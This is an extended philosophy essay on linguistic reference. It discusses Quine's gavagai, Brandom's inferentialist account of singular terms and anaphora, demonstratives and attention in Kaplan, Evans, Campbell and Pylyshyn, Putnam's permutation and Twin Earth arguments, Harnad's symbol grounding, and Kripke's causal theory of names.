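In English, we can tell rabbits from their parts by counting. One rabbit has many parts, and its ear and foot are different parts of the same rabbit. Quine thought a word refers to one kind of object rather than another only in a language with devices for identity ("is the same as"), number and quantification ("every", "some"). A speaker who could only say "Gavagai" when rabbits were around could not say where one gavagai stopped and the next began.

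The linguist should apparently learn these devices and then ask about them. But they need translating too, and Quine argued that a translator can always adjust them to suit either reading of "gavagai":

| Question to the speaker | If "gavagai" means "rabbit" | If "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part" |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the same gavagai as that? | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Is this part of the same rabbit as that? |
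| Are there two gavagai? | Are there two rabbits? | Are there parts of two rabbits? |
| Does every gavagai have a tail? | Does every rabbit have a tail? | Does every rabbit part belong to a rabbit with a tail? |

The speaker should give the same answer to each question under either translation. Fodor's answer about aardvarks and their parts has the same weakness, because he appeals to counting and so assumes that we already know which of a person's thoughts are about number and sameness.

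Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that such adjustments are harder to make than they look. Suppose a brown rabbit has one white foot, and the speaker denies that it is a white gavagai. The foot is a white rabbit part, so to make her denial true, the second translation must take "white" to mean "part of a white animal", although the same word means "white" when she applies it to a stone. This is a good reason to prefer the first translation, though Quine could reply that needing two meanings for "white" makes the second one inconvenient rather than false.

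Quine thought there was no fact about reference to discover, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. Scott Soames believes that his son Brian often referred with affection to his pet rabbit, Bigwig, and he points out that if Quine is right, we can't accept beliefs like that as true. Quine was willing to say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, but he meant only that he had chosen a translation in which it does, which is much less than Soames believes about his son.

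### Franklin and the first Postmaster General

Quine wrote that *singular terms*, such as "Franklin" and "the inventor of bifocals", "purport to refer to just one object", but he called this talk of purporting a picturesque way of alluding to their grammatical role. In *What Are Singular Terms, and Why Are There Any?*, Brandom tries to describe that role without mentioning objects.

An inferentialist needs some account of this kind. Only whole sentences can be premises or conclusions, so a word like "Franklin" can have an inferential role only through the sentences that contain it. People also understand sentences they have never encountered. Brandom thinks almost every sentence an adult utters is new, so the way people use words in familiar sentences must somehow determine how to use them in new ones.

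His account relies on *substitution inferences*, in which we get the conclusion by replacing one expression in the premise with another. For example:

Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, so the first Postmaster General of the United States invented bifocals.

The inference from "Franklin invented bifocals" to "the first Postmaster General invented bifocals" is good because Franklin was the first Postmaster General. It remains good if we replace "invented bifocals" with "walked" in both sentences, so it depends on the two singular terms and not on the predicate. The reverse inference is also good.

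Substituting one predicate for another may give a good inference in only one direction. From "Franklin walked" we can infer "Franklin moved", but he could have moved without walking. "Moved" is therefore inferentially weaker than "walked". Brandom thinks that no singular term is weaker than another in this way. On his view, substitutions between singular terms are *symmetric*, meaning they work in both directions or in neither, whereas every predicate takes part in some *asymmetric* substitutions, which work in only one.

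Singular terms therefore fall into groups whose members can all replace one another. One group contains "Franklin", "the inventor of bifocals" and "the first Postmaster General". Brandom writes that "an equivalence class of intersubstitutable terms stands for an object." He infers that no language could have only one singular term, and that there couldn't be an object that people could in principle refer to in only one way.

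A single commitment to treat two terms as interchangeable covers a huge number of inferences. Someone who accepts that Franklin was the first Postmaster General and reads that Franklin spoke French can conclude that the first Postmaster General spoke French, even if she has never seen that sentence. If she later learns that Franklin invented the lightning rod, she can apply everything she knows about him to the inventor of the lightning rod. We could train a parrot to squawk both "Franklin" and "first Postmaster General" at the same portrait, but that would only give it two responses to one thing, without carrying anything over from one to the other.

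On this account, a predicate is what is left of a sentence when we take out one or more singular terms, so it is a pattern in the sentence and not always a separate word. Brandom (2015), in *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, gives the example of "Rousseau admired Rousseau" and "Kant admired Kant", which share the pattern "*x* admired *x*". "Kant admired Rousseau" lacks this pattern, though it also contains the word "admired". We need to recognise the pattern to infer "Kant admired Kant" from "Kant admired Rousseau" and "anyone who admires someone admires himself".

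### Why names can't work in one direction only

Brandom asks why no two names are related as "walked" is to "moved". If the names *a* and *b* were, we could infer any claim about *b* from the same claim about *a*, but not always the other way round. He argues that a language with negation ("not") or a conditional ("if") cannot have such names, because both can reverse the direction of an inference.

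"Dog" and "mammal" show how the reversal works, though they aren't names. "Thera is a dog" implies "Thera is a mammal". If we add "not" to both sentences, the implication runs the other way, so "Thera is not a mammal" implies "Thera is not a dog". "Thera is not a dog" doesn't imply "Thera is not a mammal", since she might be a cat.

The argument for names is as follows, where *Pa* is any sentence that contains the name *a*, and *Pb* is the same sentence with *b* in place of *a*.

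1. Suppose that *Pb* follows from *Pa* for every pattern *P*, but that for at least one pattern, *Q*, *Qa* doesn't follow from *Qb*.
2. If the language has negation, "not *Q*" is also a pattern.
3. The rule in step 1 covers every pattern, so "not *Qb*" follows from "not *Qa*".
4. But then *Qb* can't be true unless *Qa* is, so *Qa* does follow from *Qb*. This contradicts step 1.

In symbols, with "⊢" for "we can infer", the last two steps are:

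if ¬*Qa* ⊢ ¬*Qb*, then *Qb* ⊢ *Qa*.

A rule that lets us replace *a* with *b* in every sentence therefore also lets us replace *b* with *a*.

Conditionals have the same effect. In Brandom's example, "If Thera is a dog, then Thera belongs to an anciently domesticated species" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "dog" with "mammal". For names, putting *a* for *x* in the pattern "If *Qx*, then *Qa*" gives "If *Qa*, then *Qa*", which is trivially true. The one-way rule then gives us "If *Qb*, then *Qa*", the inference it was supposed to exclude.

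This seems to prove too much, since English has negation and yet we can infer "mammal" from "dog" but not the reverse. Brandom answers that a predicate is the pattern of a whole sentence. "Thera is not a dog" has the pattern "*x* is not a dog", so the rule that takes us from "*x* is a dog" to "*x* is a mammal" doesn't apply to it. A name, by contrast, stays the same when we negate the sentence.

He also has to exclude languages in which all names and predicates work in both directions. In such a language, no sentence could be weaker than another because of the words in it, and we couldn't explain why "Franklin moved" follows from "Franklin walked" but not the other way round. So if names have to work in both directions, some predicates must work in only one.

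A language without "not" and "if" could avoid the argument. But Brandom thinks lacking these words would be a great loss, because people use them to state which inferences they accept and which claims they think are incompatible, so that others can object. He advises researchers who teach language to chimpanzees and dolphins to try teaching conditionals and quantifiers before another 200 terms and predicates.

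Geometry is an exception. Projective geometers sometimes talk about "general points", which have only some of the projective properties of particular points. Anything true of a general point is therefore true of the particular ones, but not the reverse. According to Brandom, geometers can do this because the language for projective properties has no negation or conditionals. If it did, "does not have property *F*" could be true of the general point and false of a particular one.

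### "A dog barked" and "23 is a small number"

Brandom's argument depends on the assumption that a one-way rule would have to apply in the same direction to every sentence. But people could follow a rule that changes direction after "not", and English speakers already seem to do so, with hardly any confusion. For example, "a dog" can go where a name goes, and we can infer "A mammal barked" from "A dog barked". When "It is not the case that" comes before both sentences, we infer the one about a dog from the one about a mammal.

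Brandom could reply, and most logicians would agree, that "a dog" isn't a singular term, because "A dog barked" is a general claim that at least one dog barked. But his argument was supposed to show why the expressions we substitute in this position have to work in both directions, so he can't exclude "a dog" simply because it works in only one. The argument rules out one simple kind of one-way rule for names, but leaves open whether a language with negation could have name-like words that follow a slightly more complicated one.

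Greg Restall's *A Puzzle for Brandom's Account of Singular Terms* gives an apparent counterexample that uses real singular terms: "23 is a small number, so 22 is a small number." This inference is good whatever we count as small, but the reverse may not be. The example works equally well with "is smaller than *N*", where *N* is a fixed number, so it doesn't depend on the vagueness of "small". It doesn't depend on numbers either, since we can infer "Wellington is south of Sydney" from "Wellington is south of Melbourne", but not the other way round.

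Brandom could reply that only the general rules for substitution have to be symmetric, which is all his argument supports. Restall accepts that there are no *general* asymmetries between singular terms. For example, no rule lets us replace "23" with "22" in every sentence, because we can't infer "22 is prime" from "23 is prime". In contrast, we can infer that someone moved from the fact that they walked, whoever they are.

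But this reply raises a problem for another part of his account. Brandom says that a term has a "primary" occurrence in a sentence only if general rules of substitution settle which inferences we can make by replacing it. Those rules don't settle whether we can replace "23" with "22" in "23 is a small number", so "23" apparently doesn't have a primary occurrence even there. Brandom can't want this result, because he introduced primary occurrences to set aside much stranger sentences.

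### When substitution fails

Suppose someone believes that the first Postmaster General was a printer. It doesn't follow that she believes that the inventor of bifocals was a printer, since she may not know that Benjamin Franklin was both. Substitution also fails inside quotation marks. The sentence "'Franklin' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Franklin" with "the first Postmaster General".

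An occurrence of a term is *extensional* if we can replace the term with another for the same thing without affecting whether the sentence is true. A referentialist can explain why "Franklin" is extensional in "Franklin walked" by saying that the sentence's truth depends on which man the name refers to, not on how we refer to him. Brandom can't begin with that explanation, because he wants to explain reference by substitution. He says that his rules apply only to primary occurrences, and that we can explain the others later.

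His definitions seem to be circular. The rules determine which substitutions are good for primary occurrences, and an occurrence is primary if the rules determine which substitutions are good. We could try to avoid this by starting with a list of sentences, but the result would depend on which sentences we chose. If we considered only "*x* walked", we could interchange the names of any two people who walked. If we included quotations, we could hardly interchange any two terms. We want a list in between, but the natural way to choose it is to ask which sentences are about the object and not about its name or somebody's beliefs.

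*Inferentialism and Singular Reference* (McCullagh, 2005) argues that this problem defeats Brandom's account. McCullagh thinks Brandom needs something like the distinction between extensional and other occurrences, but that the rules of inference for different occurrences vary too much to divide them into two kinds. For example, if the current Postmaster General knows who invented bifocals, we can usually make the substitution when reporting her beliefs, but not when reporting those of her less well-informed deputy. This seems a more serious problem than Restall's, because we can't state Brandom's general rules until we know which sentences they cover.

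### Does substitution explain reference?

Historians discovered that Franklin invented bifocals by studying evidence about him. Referentialists can say that substituting "the inventor of bifocals" for "Franklin" is good *because* both expressions refer to him, and that treating them as interchangeable didn't make this true. Brandom can accept that the historians' evidence shows us which substitutions to make. He is trying to explain what we do when we treat an expression as the name of an object, which we can also do when we are wrong about the object or when there isn't one. For example, many speakers use "Santa Claus" and "Father Christmas" interchangeably, and both names purport to refer to someone.

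Brandom also says that asking why there are singular terms is one way of asking why there are objects. He means that singular terms explain why what we talk about comes divided into objects with properties and relations, not that the objects themselves depend on language to exist. Even this is hard to accept, because the chimpanzee that looks for a grape under the second cup seems to distinguish one cup from another without any terms to substitute.

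Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, object to Brandom's whole approach of starting with sentences. In their view, sentences mean what they do because of what their words mean, not the other way round. They argue that the meaning of a sentence doesn't even determine the meanings of its words. "John loves Mary" would mean the same as it does now if "John" referred to Mary, "Mary" referred to John and "loves" meant "is loved by". They accept that people may learn a language by starting with whole sentences, but they think this is irrelevant to whether word meanings depend on sentence meanings.

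Brandom can answer that words get their meaning from all the sentences that contain them. If "John" referred to Mary and "bald" kept its meaning, "John is bald" would be about Mary's hair, and we could detect the swap. But we could hide the swap by also changing what "bald" means, as Quine's translator adjusted "same" and "two" to suit rabbit parts. Putnam later extended this kind of reinterpretation to a whole language.

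Brandom's groups of interchangeable terms don't rule out such reinterpretations. Suppose "Franklin" refers to Franklin's head, "the first Postmaster General" refers to the first Postmaster General's head, and "spoke French" is true of the heads of people who spoke French. If we reinterpret the other names and predicates in the same way, all the substitutions in our examples about Franklin remain good, and in the same directions. The account may explain how a term can purport to refer to one object, but not why "Franklin" refers to the man rather than his head. Adding people's responses to what they see doesn't obviously help, since anyone who met Franklin would also have seen his head.

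## Can pointing or attention secure reference without inference?

Substitutions may leave open whether "Franklin" refers to a man or his head, but perhaps somebody once settled this by pointing and saying "That's Franklin." "This" and "that" are *demonstratives*, expressions whose reference depends on the occasion of use. They look like the best case for reference that comes before inference. A child can point at an animal and ask "What's that?" without being able to describe it or say what follows from its presence. If she still refers to the animal, other words could perhaps get their reference from acts like hers.

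### One rule, two dogs

Suppose Ann points at a terrier and says "That is brown", while Ben points at a spaniel and says the same words. In one sense they mean the same thing, because they follow the same rule: "that" refers to whatever the speaker is pointing at. But they have also said different things, because if the terrier were white, Ann would be wrong and Ben could still be right.

In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan calls the rule an expression's *character* and what the expression contributes on a particular occasion its *content*. For a sentence, we can think of the two as functions:

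character: contexts → contents

content: circumstances → truth values

The context, including who is speaking and what she is pointing at, gives Ann's sentence a content about the terrier. We can then ask whether that content is true, or whether it would have been true if things had been different.

Kaplan holds that demonstratives are "directly referential", so the content of Ann's "that" is the terrier itself, not a description such as "the dog Ann is pointing at". If Ann had kept her hands in her pockets, nobody would have been pointing at the terrier, but it would still have been brown, so what she actually said would still have been true.

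The rule for "I" is enough to determine whom a speaker refers to, but the rule for "that" also requires a demonstration, usually a pointing gesture. The demonstration can fail, for example if the speaker is hallucinating or says "that vine" while pointing at two intertwined vines. Kaplan doesn't analyse in detail what makes a gesture a demonstration of one thing, so he explains how the terrier contributes to what Ann says but not how she picks it out.

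### Knowing which thing someone means

Gareth Evans took from Bertrand Russell the principle that nobody can think about a thing without knowing which thing it is. In *The Varieties of Reference*, he argued that getting information from an object isn't enough for ordinary demonstrative thought about it. The thinker must also be able to locate the object in the space around her, which means, roughly, knowing which way to turn or reach to get to it, and she must understand that this place is in a world other people share. A guard who watches a man on a security screen without knowing where the camera is gets plenty of information from him but can't locate him, so on Evans's view she can't think about him in this way. She can still think of him as "the man on this screen", but that is partly a description.

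The requirement seems too strong if it demands a correct belief about where the object is. Someone who looks at a cup through a prism may reach several inches to the left of it while still thinking about that cup. Evans could answer that she would find the cup if she kept her eyes on it and corrected her reach. But then her thought seems to be about the cup because she is attending to it, and her ability to find it results from that attention.

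Campbell's *Reference and Consciousness* (2002) gives attention this central role. Suppose a friend at a crowded party says, "That woman is a judge." You understand the words, and the woman is in your field of view, but you don't know whom he means until you single her out. Campbell claims that your knowledge of whom he means consists in consciously attending to her. Ingar Brinck's review of the book traces the idea to Russell, who thought we can name some things simply because we are acquainted with them.

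For Campbell, this knowledge explains and justifies how you use "that woman". To check whether that woman is wearing a ring, you look at her hand and not her neighbour's, and you are right to do so because she is the one you are attending to. An inferentialist would reverse the explanation and say that "that woman" refers to her because of what we count as evidence for claims containing the phrase and what we conclude from them.

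Experiments on vision give Campbell some support. Pylyshyn's *The Empirical Case for Bare Demonstratives in Vision* describes work by Anne Treisman and colleagues in which people had to name digits in the middle of a display. They often reported seeing a red X and a green O elsewhere in the display when it had contained a green X and a red O. Without attending to the letters, they noticed the right colours and shapes but combined them wrongly, so they could not check whether "That X is red" was true.

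These results don't show that the attention has to be conscious. Barkasi, in *The role of experience in demonstrative thought*, agrees that attention sets the target of a demonstrative thought, but argues that visual information could guide attention by means other than conscious experience. Campbell can reply that a person with blindsight, who points accurately at things he says he can't see, is only guessing which thing "that" refers to. This seems right about knowledge of reference, but it leaves open whether reference itself requires consciousness. *Reference and attention*, a reply to Campbell, says that his claim is safe only on its weakest reading, that people who consciously attend to a thing can normally refer to it, which tells us very little about how they do it.

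### Following identical crosses

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn looked for something like "this" at an earlier stage of vision. People take in a scene bit by bit, so if you notice that a dot is inside a circle, and a moment later that a dot is blue, you need to know whether it is the same dot. Your visual system could store a description of the dot and search for a match, but it would need a new description every time the dot moved or changed. Pylyshyn proposed that early vision has four or five *visual indexes*, each of which stays with an object as it moves. An index picks out its object through a causal connection, without any description or concept of it.

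In *Tracking multiple independent targets*, Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) tested the idea on seven students. Each saw ten identical white crosses on a screen, and between one and five of them flashed to mark them as targets. All ten then moved about for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random, while the student stared at a square in the centre. During this time a solid white square briefly replaced one or more crosses in turn, and the student had to press a key only when it replaced a target. Even with five targets, the students responded correctly 85.6% of the time.

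Since the crosses looked alike, the students could only have recognised the targets by keeping track of them. They might have done this by shifting attention from one target to the next, memorising each position and later returning to the cross nearest to it. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which, by their calculation, this method would succeed at most about 40% of the time, but participants scored 87%.

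Later work has made the conclusion less secure. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, point out that the calculation assumed attention moves continuously from place to place, whereas more recent evidence suggests that it jumps. They also cite an experiment Pylyshyn published in 2004, in which each target had a label at the start. After ten seconds, people could pick out 70% of the targets but correctly label only 30%. If each target had its own index, people should have known which target was which.

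Pylyshyn suggested that indexes might switch when objects come close together, so Ayare and Srivastava kept the objects well apart and moved them as in a shell game. Even in trials where the twelve participants picked out every target, they mislabelled about 15% of the targets when there were three and 20% when there were four. Ayare and Srivastava don't consider this decisive, because indexes might guide tracking without being available for anything else.

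There is also evidence against the fixed limit of four or five objects. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, report that people can follow eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one fast one, and that researchers now agree tracking relies on attention. In their own experiments, people's brains responded more strongly to discs they were tracking than to identical discs they were ignoring. This fits Campbell's emphasis on attention better than it fits indexes that work before attention.

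Even if visual indexes exist, they may not represent anything, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Pylyshyn defines a visible object as whatever attracts an index, and says that it counts as the same object only because the index stays with it. He accepts that objects in this sense depend on the mind, but it also seems to follow that an index can never be on the wrong object. If a student loses a target and follows another cross instead, this is a mistake only because she was trying to follow the crosses that had flashed, and the index alone doesn't set that goal.

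### From "now" to "then"

In the first chapter of his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), Hegel uses "this", "here" and "now" to argue against "sense certainty", the view that our most secure knowledge comes from passively taking in what is in front of us, without classifying it or comparing it with anything. He asks us to write down "Now is night" and reread the note at noon, when the same words are no longer true.

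Brandom (2016), in *Immediacy, Generality, and Recollection*, warns against finding here the bad argument that "this" must stand for a very general property that everything has, because we can call anything "this". Calling something "this" doesn't attribute any property to it. Similarly, "bank" applies to the sides of rivers and to financial institutions without standing for a property they share.

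He finds two better arguments in the chapter. One is that what we take in at night excludes what we take in by day, but not what we take in when we see a tree. So even someone who only points out what is there deals with things that fall into kinds according to what they exclude. This is plausible if she takes in something like the claim that it is night. It works less well for pointing at a dog, since one dog doesn't exclude another.

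The other argument is about how we keep referring to something we have picked out. Each "now" picks out a moment that soon passes, and saying "now" again picks out a different one. To refer to the earlier moment, we need a word like "then", which takes its reference from the earlier "now". This is *anaphora*, the dependence of one expression on an earlier one for its reference, as "it" depends on "that dog" in "That dog is limping, so it needs a vet." Brandom concludes that "deixis presupposes anaphora", where deixis is the use of demonstratives. He thinks a language could have anaphora without demonstratives, although nobody could use it to report observations. He thinks the reverse is impossible, because without anaphora "this" would be a mere noise, or an exclamation like "ouch".

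Two short arguments show why he thinks so:

- This is white. This is cylindrical. So something is both white and cylindrical.
- This is white. It is cylindrical. So something is both white and cylindrical.

The version that repeats "this" is a bad argument if the speaker moves her finger from a sheet of paper to a pencil. Geoff Georgi discusses a case in which the reference changes within a single sentence: "He is sad, because he is leaving", said while pointing first at Bill and then at Tim. The version with "it" avoids this problem, because "it" refers to whatever "this" did. We can carry what we learn from one sentence to another just by repeating a name like "Franklin", but not just by repeating a demonstrative. Brandom notes that we could also name a piece of chalk "Charlie" and use that name instead of "it". So his argument requires a way of referring to the same thing again, but not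 necessarily pronouns.

### Does "that" depend on "it"?

A demonstrative would be of little use if nobody could refer to the same thing again, but it doesn't follow that its reference comes from inference. "It" refers to the limping dog because "that dog" already did, and Brandom himself says that the pronoun inherits its content from the demonstrative. Similarly, a photograph would be of little use if nobody could look at it later, but its viewers don't make it a photograph of Judy rather than Trudy.

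Brandom can answer that he is explaining how an utterance can refer at all, not which thing it refers to. In chess, pushing a piece of wood counts as a move only because there are rules about what may happen next, but the player's hand determines where the piece goes. Similarly, perhaps "that" refers only because people can go on to reason about what it picks out, while Ann's finger determines that it picks out the terrier. This is a reasonable position, but Brandom would then be accepting much of what a referentialist wanted, because pointing or attention would determine which thing the utterance refers to.

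People can probably also refer to the same thing again without inference. Someone who keeps watching a piece of chalk can notice that it is white, then that it is cylindrical, and conclude that it is both without inferring that it is the same piece. If she added the premise "This is the same as that", she would need to know that its two demonstratives referred to the same things as the demonstratives in her other premises. Another premise would raise the same question. At some point she has to take the sameness for granted, and her continued attention to the chalk seems a good reason to do so.

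A dog that sees a ball roll behind a sofa and waits for it at the other end seems to have kept the same ball in mind without anaphora. Brandom can accept this, since he is concerned only with claims and concepts, but then his argument shows only that anaphora is necessary for making claims about a thing, not for representing it.

The tracking experiments do give Brandom some support. A person who has followed four circles correctly but no longer knows which one was labeled "2" can't apply what she learned about circle 2 to the circle in front of her. So keeping a thing in view doesn't guarantee that we can think of it as the thing we thought about before.

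### The dog, its colour or its surface

When Ann points at the terrier, she also points at its colour and at the surface facing her. We can't use Evans's requirement to work out which she means, because all three are in the same place. In Seltzer's everyday example, a speaker has to explain that he called the coffee hot, not the mug, so the mug is safe to pick up.

Attention narrows the range of possible referents. Pylyshyn cites experiments in which people compared two features faster when both belonged to one object than when they belonged to different objects, even though the features were equally far apart. People can also keep tracking objects that vanish and reappear as if they had passed behind something, but they do much worse if the objects shrink away and then grow back. Vision seems to favour things that last and move as a unit. This gives us some reason to think that Ann is attending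 to the dog rather than its colour, but it doesn't rule out the dog's surface, which moves with the dog.

Indexes don't distinguish the dog from its surface either. Pylyshyn and Storm described an index as staying with a feature on the retina, which counts as the same feature as long as it corresponds to a single feature outside. The dog, its surface and its retinal image all help cause what happens in Ann's brain, so a purely causal account of indexes faces the same difficulty as Dretske's and Fodor's theories.

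Ann could settle the matter by saying "that dog" or "that colour". Philosophers call nouns like "dog" *sortals* because they specify what counts as one thing of a kind and what counts as the same thing later. Pylyshyn thinks we can pick something out without a sortal. *Reference, perception, and attention* (2009) agrees with Campbell that a demonstrative has its reference before we apply any sortal. But it argues that this reference can't depend on attention to objects, because such attention would already involve sortals.

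We can refer to something without knowing what kind of thing it is. Someone who sees a dark shape on a path at night can ask "What's that?" and learn that it is a dog, or only a coat. Still, she wouldn't be satisfied with the answer "dark brown" or "a surface", so she seems to have some idea of the sort of thing she is asking about.

Brandom would look at what Ann is prepared to say next, as he did with the physicist and the mu meson. If she adds "It's hungry", she meant the dog, and if she adds "It would look good on my kitchen walls", she meant the colour. Hearers often find out what a speaker meant this way, but it doesn't exclude every alternative. As with "gavagai", we could reinterpret "is hungry" as "is the surface of a hungry animal".

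If someone interrupts Ann after "Look at that", it is natural to think she already meant something in particular. Brandom could appeal to what she would have gone on to say. But the most likely reason she would have said "It's hungry" is that she was already thinking about the dog. Even so, to think of it as something that could be hungry, she needs some idea of what animals are like, which she doesn't get just by pointing or looking.

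## How does a web of inferences reach the world?

Much of our idea of what animals are like consists of connections between thoughts, such as the inference that a hungry animal wants food. Inferences connect words with other words, and critics of inferentialism object that we could add such connections forever without explaining why any of the words are about dogs. Putnam made this objection precise.

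### Three objects and a shift

A small language could describe a world that contains only a dog, a cat and a cherry. If we shifted the reference of every word by one place, words that applied to the dog would apply to the cat, words that applied to the cat would apply to the cherry, and words that applied to the cherry would apply to the dog.

| Expression | Usually applies to | After the shift, applies to |
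|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Felix" | the cat | the cherry |
| "Ruby" | the cherry | the dog |
| "is an animal" | the dog, the cat | the cat, the cherry |
| "is red" | the cherry | the dog |
| "chases" | the dog and the cat, in that order | the cat and the cherry, in that order |

"Rex is an animal" is still true, because "Rex" now refers to the cat and "is an animal" applies to it. "Ruby is an animal" is still false, because "Ruby" now refers to the dog and "is an animal" no longer applies to it. "Rex chases Felix" is still true and "Felix chases Rex" still false.

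The same holds for every other sentence. If *s*(*x*) is the object that comes after *x* in the shift, then a name *a* that used to refer to *x* now refers to *s*(*x*), and a predicate *F* now applies to *s*(*x*) exactly when it used to apply to *x*. So "*a* is *F*" is true after the shift if and only if it was true before. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "if" keep their truth values because their parts do. "Everything is *F*" keeps its truth value because each object comes after exactly one object in the shift.

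We can also apply the shift to situations that don't arise, such as one in which the cat chases the dog. Each sentence is then true in exactly the same possible situations as before. If a good inference is one that can't take us from truths to a falsehood, the shift doesn't change which inferences are good. So the inferences don't determine whether "Felix" refers to a cat or a cherry.

In 1981 Putnam showed how to reinterpret the words of ordinary English without changing when its sentences are true. In his example, "A cat is on a mat" stays true in all the same situations, although in the actual world "cat" now refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that Putnam didn't believe reference is so indeterminate. He was arguing against metaphysical realists, who think that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false.

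A natural reply is that cats cause us to say "cat" and cherries don't. Putnam answered that this just adds another sentence to our theory, and we can reinterpret "cause" along with the theory's other words. David Lewis objected in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that a causal theory requires our words to refer to what actually causes us to use them, not merely that a sentence about causes be true. Lewis seems right, because a causal connection doesn't depend on anyone's describing it. But we would still need to know which causal connection determines reference, and Dretske and Fodor had trouble specifying it.

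### The same inferences about different liquids

Nobody thinks that "Felix" really refers to a cherry, but in his Twin Earth example, Putnam (1973) described two references that many people find equally natural. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. It looks and tastes the same, and people there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would make all the same inferences, for example that water puts out fires and that it is safe to drink after boiling. But Putnam thinks the first woman's word refers to H2O and her double's to XYZ, so the first woman would be wrong if she visited Twin Earth and called a glass of XYZ "water".

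Putnam attacked two assumptions that philosophers often held together: that understanding a word is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning settles what it applies to. Terms with different meanings can apply to the same things, as "creature with a kidney" and "creature with a heart" do. But the two assumptions imply that people in the same psychological state must be talking about the same things. The two women seem to be a counterexample.

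Aydede discusses a version of this case, with two communities in a wood, and suggests that perhaps each word applies to both liquids. Some words do work this way. People used "jade" for two different minerals before anyone could tell them apart, and still do. But we don't count iron pyrites as gold, though many people have mistaken it for gold, and "water" seems more like "gold" than "jade". If so, inferential role doesn't settle reference, at least when it includes only what goes on in a speaker's head.

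### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad (1990) raised a similar problem about learning a language from words alone. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes his example, in which a system tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more strings, in what Harnad called a merry-go-round. His *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). The problem resembles Searle's Chinese Room, but Harnad was criticising only programs that manipulate symbols by rules. He thought a system could solve it by connecting some of its symbols to what it senses.

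Perhaps only a few words need such connections. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "large", "large" as "big", "person" as "human", "human" as "person", and "giant" as "large person". Someone who knows none of these words can't learn them from the dictionary, because the definitions form two circles. But if she learns "large" and "person" in some other way, she can look up the other three. She needs one word from each circle, so any of four pairs would work.

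In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues applied this method to four real dictionaries. They first repeatedly removed words that didn't help to define any others, which left about 10% of the dictionary. The smallest set of words that breaks every circle of definitions contained about 1% of the dictionary, which would be fewer than 500 of the 47,147 words in the smallest of the four. The researchers treated each definition as an unordered list of words and used only the first meaning of each word, so somebody who knew only that 1% would probably find it much harder to learn the rest than this result suggests.

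They suggest that people can learn the words in such a set through their senses, by trying to sort things into categories and finding out whether they were right. But about half of each set comes from a group of words that are, on average, no more concrete than most of the dictionary, and it isn't obvious that people could learn all of those by looking and touching. The parrot also sorts things correctly. An inferentialist can agree that a person with only a dictionary is missing something, but deny that adding trained detectors would give her the meanings. These detectors also face the disjunction problem, since a fox might set off the one for "dog".

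### Names that pass from speaker to speaker

Kripke and Putnam thought that what a word refers to depends on its history. Suppose two parents name their baby Richard Feynman. Their friends learn the name from them, other people learn it from the friends, and each new speaker intends to refer to the same person as the speaker she learned it from. Eventually someone learns the name who knows only that Feynman was a physicist. That description fits thousands of people, but she still refers to Feynman, because her use of the name goes back through the other speakers to him.

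People can refer to someone even when most of what they believe about him is false. Kurt Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and many people know nothing else about him. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. If "Gödel" referred to whoever best fitted the inferences people make with the name, it would refer to Schmidt. Kripke thought the name would obviously still refer to Gödel, and that people would be wrong about who found the proof.

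Putnam gave a similar account of "water", on which people use the word for whatever is the same liquid as the samples around them. They don't need to know what makes something the same liquid, so the word could refer to H2O in 1750. Ordinary speakers can also rely on experts, as the woman who can't tell elms from beeches does. Aydede cites Michael Devitt's classification, which separates this theory from other causal theories. In this theory, reference depends on the history of the particular use of a word. In Fodor's, it depends on what reliably causes words of that kind, and in Millikan's, on what they are for.

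Kripke's chain of speakers seems the best explanation of how people can refer to things they know little about. But naming something is a lot like pointing at it, so we still need to know why the name is for the baby and not for the baby's surface. The speakers in the chain also intend to keep the same reference, and we need to explain how that intention is about anything. Kripke, unlike Fodor, wasn't trying to explain reference in terms of things that have no meaning. Even the intention isn't always enough, as Gareth Evans showed with the name "Madagascar". It once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island through a misunderstanding, though the people who misunderstood presumably meant to use the name as others did.

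Brandom can accept most of this theory, because he thinks later uses of a name can depend on earlier ones through anaphora, the way "it" depends on "that dog". The truth of "Gödel was Austrian" then depends on the man at the start of the chain of uses, even if the speaker can't describe him correctly. But anaphora only passes reference on, so Brandom also needs to explain where the reference comes from.

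### Perception, action and what the shaman believes

Brandom denies that he left the world out. In his view, the web includes Sellars's moves into and out of language, from perception to claims and from claims to action. Brandom gives the example of a microbiologist who concludes from a patient's symptoms that some bacteria are *E. coli*. If she is right, a certain stain shouldn't turn them purple, but she applies it and sees that they are purple. She isn't entitled to both claims, so she has to reconsider the symptoms, the stain or something else. Other people who take her to be reliable about colours can infer from her report that the bacteria are purple.

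Somebody who can do all this is much better off than Harnad's system with its dictionary. Brandom can also say that "water" doesn't have the same inferential role for the two women in 1750 after all, since one responds to H2O and the other to XYZ. This answer works only if we count just the liquids they actually meet, because each woman would respond in the same way to the other's liquid.

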